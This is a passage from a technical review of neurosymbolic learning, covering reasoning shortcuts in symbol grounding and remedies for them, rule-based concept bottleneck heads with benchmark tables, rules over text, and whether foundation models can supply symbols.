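| 0 and 0 | yes | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 3 | yes | 3 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | yes | 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | yes | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | no | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | no | 4 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

The system gets every training answer right, and the addition rule exactly describes what it does with its symbols. The mistake appears only with new combinations. More pictures of the same four pairs would not correct it, because the labels fit four different readings equally well. The pair 0 and 0 fixes the reading of 0, and the pair 3 and 3 fixes the reading of 3. The readings of 1 and 2 then only have to add up to 3, so they could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 0 and 3, or 3 and 0.

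*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a similar swap of 1 and 2, and traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which networks satisfy a constraint such as "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. Marra and colleagues give another crude example, in which the only label for three pictures of digits is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every picture as 0.

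Marra and colleagues also describe a more dangerous example, in which a car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians. Since both lead to the same action, the network can classify pedestrians as red lights without making any mistakes in training. If someone then reuses its symbols in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance's rules are correct and an inspector would approve them. But the ambulance will drive on when a pedestrian steps out, because the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

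### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the addition example, one picture labelled 1 would be enough, as would one extra pair of pictures, 0 and 1, labelled with their sum. But the labels have to resolve the ambiguity, and even a thousand pictures labelled 0 or 3 would leave 1 and 2 as uncertain as before.

Another remedy is to require the network to rebuild each picture from its symbol. This rules out readings that give two digits the same symbol, because the symbol doesn't determine which digit to draw. It can't rule out a swap, since a network that consistently labels 1s as "2" and 2s as "1" can still rebuild both. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both remedies.

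Other methods try to detect the ambiguity. BEARS, described in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), trains several perception networks and pushes them to differ. If some label a picture 1 and others label it 2, the disagreement is a sign that the training data do not determine which label is correct. The user still has to find that out.

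A single network has difficulty expressing this kind of doubt if it treats its readings as independent. Suppose it gives the pictures of 1 and 2 a 50% chance each of being either digit. The sum is 3 only if the two readings differ:

```
P(sum = 3)  =  P(1 then 2) + P(2 then 1)
            =  0.5 × 0.5   + 0.5 × 0.5    =  0.5
```

A network that commits to one reading gives the correct sum a probability of 1 even if that reading is wrong, so training rewards false confidence. NeSy-DM, which the same paper also reviews, uses a model that can link the readings. It could represent "either 1 then 2, or 2 then 1, but never the same digit twice", which gives the correct sum a probability of 1 while staying uncertain about which reading is right.

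The paper proposes adding an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate to one another. In its experiments, this improved results only when the ontology contained information that resolved the ambiguity. In the digit example, knowing that 1 and 2 are both digits would not help.

None of these methods eliminates shortcuts in every case. Marconato and colleagues analysed several remedies in theory and in experiments, and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk.

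### Rules over concepts that people have defined

To train a concept bottleneck model, people must choose a list of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and label them in the training images. One network learns to predict the concepts, and a second model, the head, predicts the class from them. The head is usually a weighted sum, but it can also be a set of rules.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FLARE, their rule network for tabular data, as a head on three image datasets. CUB has 200 kinds of bird and 112 concepts, SUN has 717 kinds of scene and 102 concepts, and Derm7pt has five groups of skin diagnoses and 12 concepts from a medical checklist. All the heads used concepts predicted by the same type of image network. LogicCBM and Deep Concept Reasoner are rule-based heads designed to use such concepts. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

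| Head | CUB (birds) | SUN (scenes) | Derm7pt (skin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 43.93 | 12.44 | 45.35 |
| Logistic regression | 43.58 | 10.89 | 36.52 |
| LogicCBM | 38.50 | 7.06 | 28.77 |
| RRL | 28.52 | 6.34 | 28.10 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 25.44 | 0.01 | 31.77 |
| NeuRules | 23.04 | 4.21 | 26.21 |

On the bird photographs, the scores of FLARE and logistic regression differ by less than the variation between runs. The older rule networks scored at least 15 points below logistic regression. As with the tabular data, FLARE's designers ran the comparison. It covers only different heads and includes no network that classifies the photographs directly, so it does not measure how much using concepts reduces accuracy.

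The heads in the table learned from predicted concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained each head on the true concepts and then tested it on predicted ones. Logistic regression then scored slightly higher than FLARE on the birds, at 45.53 against 44.27. On the skin images, FLARE's score fell from 45.35 to 35.06, while logistic regression's rose from 36.52 to 39.53.

A head that learns from predicted concepts can adapt to the image network's mistakes, which may explain FLARE's higher score on the skin images. But its rules then describe the image network's predictions. If that network often mistakes one skin feature for another, the head can learn a rule that works because of the mistake, and a doctor who applied it by eye would get worse results.

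### Text as symbols

Text already consists of symbols, but rules usually need symbols other than words. The simplest approach is to use the presence of each word as a condition. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did something close to this when they tested FLARE on three collections of scientific articles linked by citations. The task was to predict an article's topic, and the rules could use features of the article and its neighbours. The table compares FLARE's accuracy with that of two standard graph neural networks.

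| Collection | FLARE | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.60% | 81.70% | 83.27% |
| Citeseer | 57.00% | 70.87% | 71.40% |
| PubMed | 78.03% | 79.07% | 77.77% |

FLARE kept up on PubMed but fell about 14 points behind on Citeseer, which has 3,703 features and only 120 labelled articles. With so few examples, many irrelevant words will fit the labels by chance.

Conditions on single words also ignore word order. "The bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so a system has to extract a fact such as `sued(bank,customer)` to tell them apart. The program that extracts this fact has the same role as the perception network for images. If it swaps the two names, every later rule works with a false fact.

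Language models can also translate written knowledge into logic. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of constraints and used the resulting formulas to restrict what a neural network could predict. The language models translated the constraints to a meaningful extent, especially when the descriptions were detailed, and formulas with valid syntax could lead to good predictions even when they contained errors.

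Some errors matter more than others. One of the paper's examples is a rule for a car:

```
if the light is green and the road is clear, then move forward
```

If a language model left out the condition about the road, the formula would forbid the car from staying still at any green light. In a system that gives forbidden outcomes zero probability, the car could not wait for a pedestrian, however clearly one appeared in the camera image. Leaving out the whole rule would be less harmful, because the network could still learn when to stop.

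These experiments are weak evidence about how accurate rule networks are on text in general. Models can do better on the article collections by using links between articles as well as words, and the comparison on those collections includes no language model. Bortolotti and colleagues tested the translation of constraints, which is a different task from learning rules that classify sentences.

### Can foundation models supply the symbols?

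A foundation model, such as a large language model that also accepts images, has learned names for thousands of objects and properties. One could ask it which objects a picture contains and give its answers to a rule learner. This would remove most of the labelling and make private meanings less likely, because the model learned its words from people.

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* presents evidence for this view. Its system combines a multimodal language model with inductive logic programming, and the paper credits the language model with filling the gap in perception that harmed NEUMANN. In the γILP experiments, three language models gave the same meaning to each unnamed predicate. GPT-5 also found complete rules for all six digit tasks, including the two that γILP failed to solve, even though the researchers had replaced the relation names with random strings.

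Recent studies have found that widely used open-weight models can struggle to identify symbols in data, which is partly why Bortolotti and colleagues gave their language models a full list of symbols and meanings. On the Kandinsky patterns, GPT-5 scored 38% at recognising pictures with at least one red object, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%. The test gave the models a few examples and asked them to classify whole pictures, so GPT-5 may have seen the red objects but guessed the wrong pattern. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may be more reliable.

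Marra and colleagues add that concepts taken from a pre-trained model may inherit that model's mistakes about what they mean. If a foundation model applies the label `pedestrian` to people on foot but not to people in wheelchairs, a rule that stops the car for pedestrians would be readable and faithful to the system's symbols, but would not stop the car for someone in a wheelchair.

Using a foundation model therefore makes symbols easier to obtain, but someone still has to compare them with labelled images. A consistent swap, such as reading 1s as 2s, would show up within a few pictures, but a rare gap like the one about wheelchairs could easily go unnoticed in a test on hundreds of street scenes unless the tester thought to include wheelchairs.
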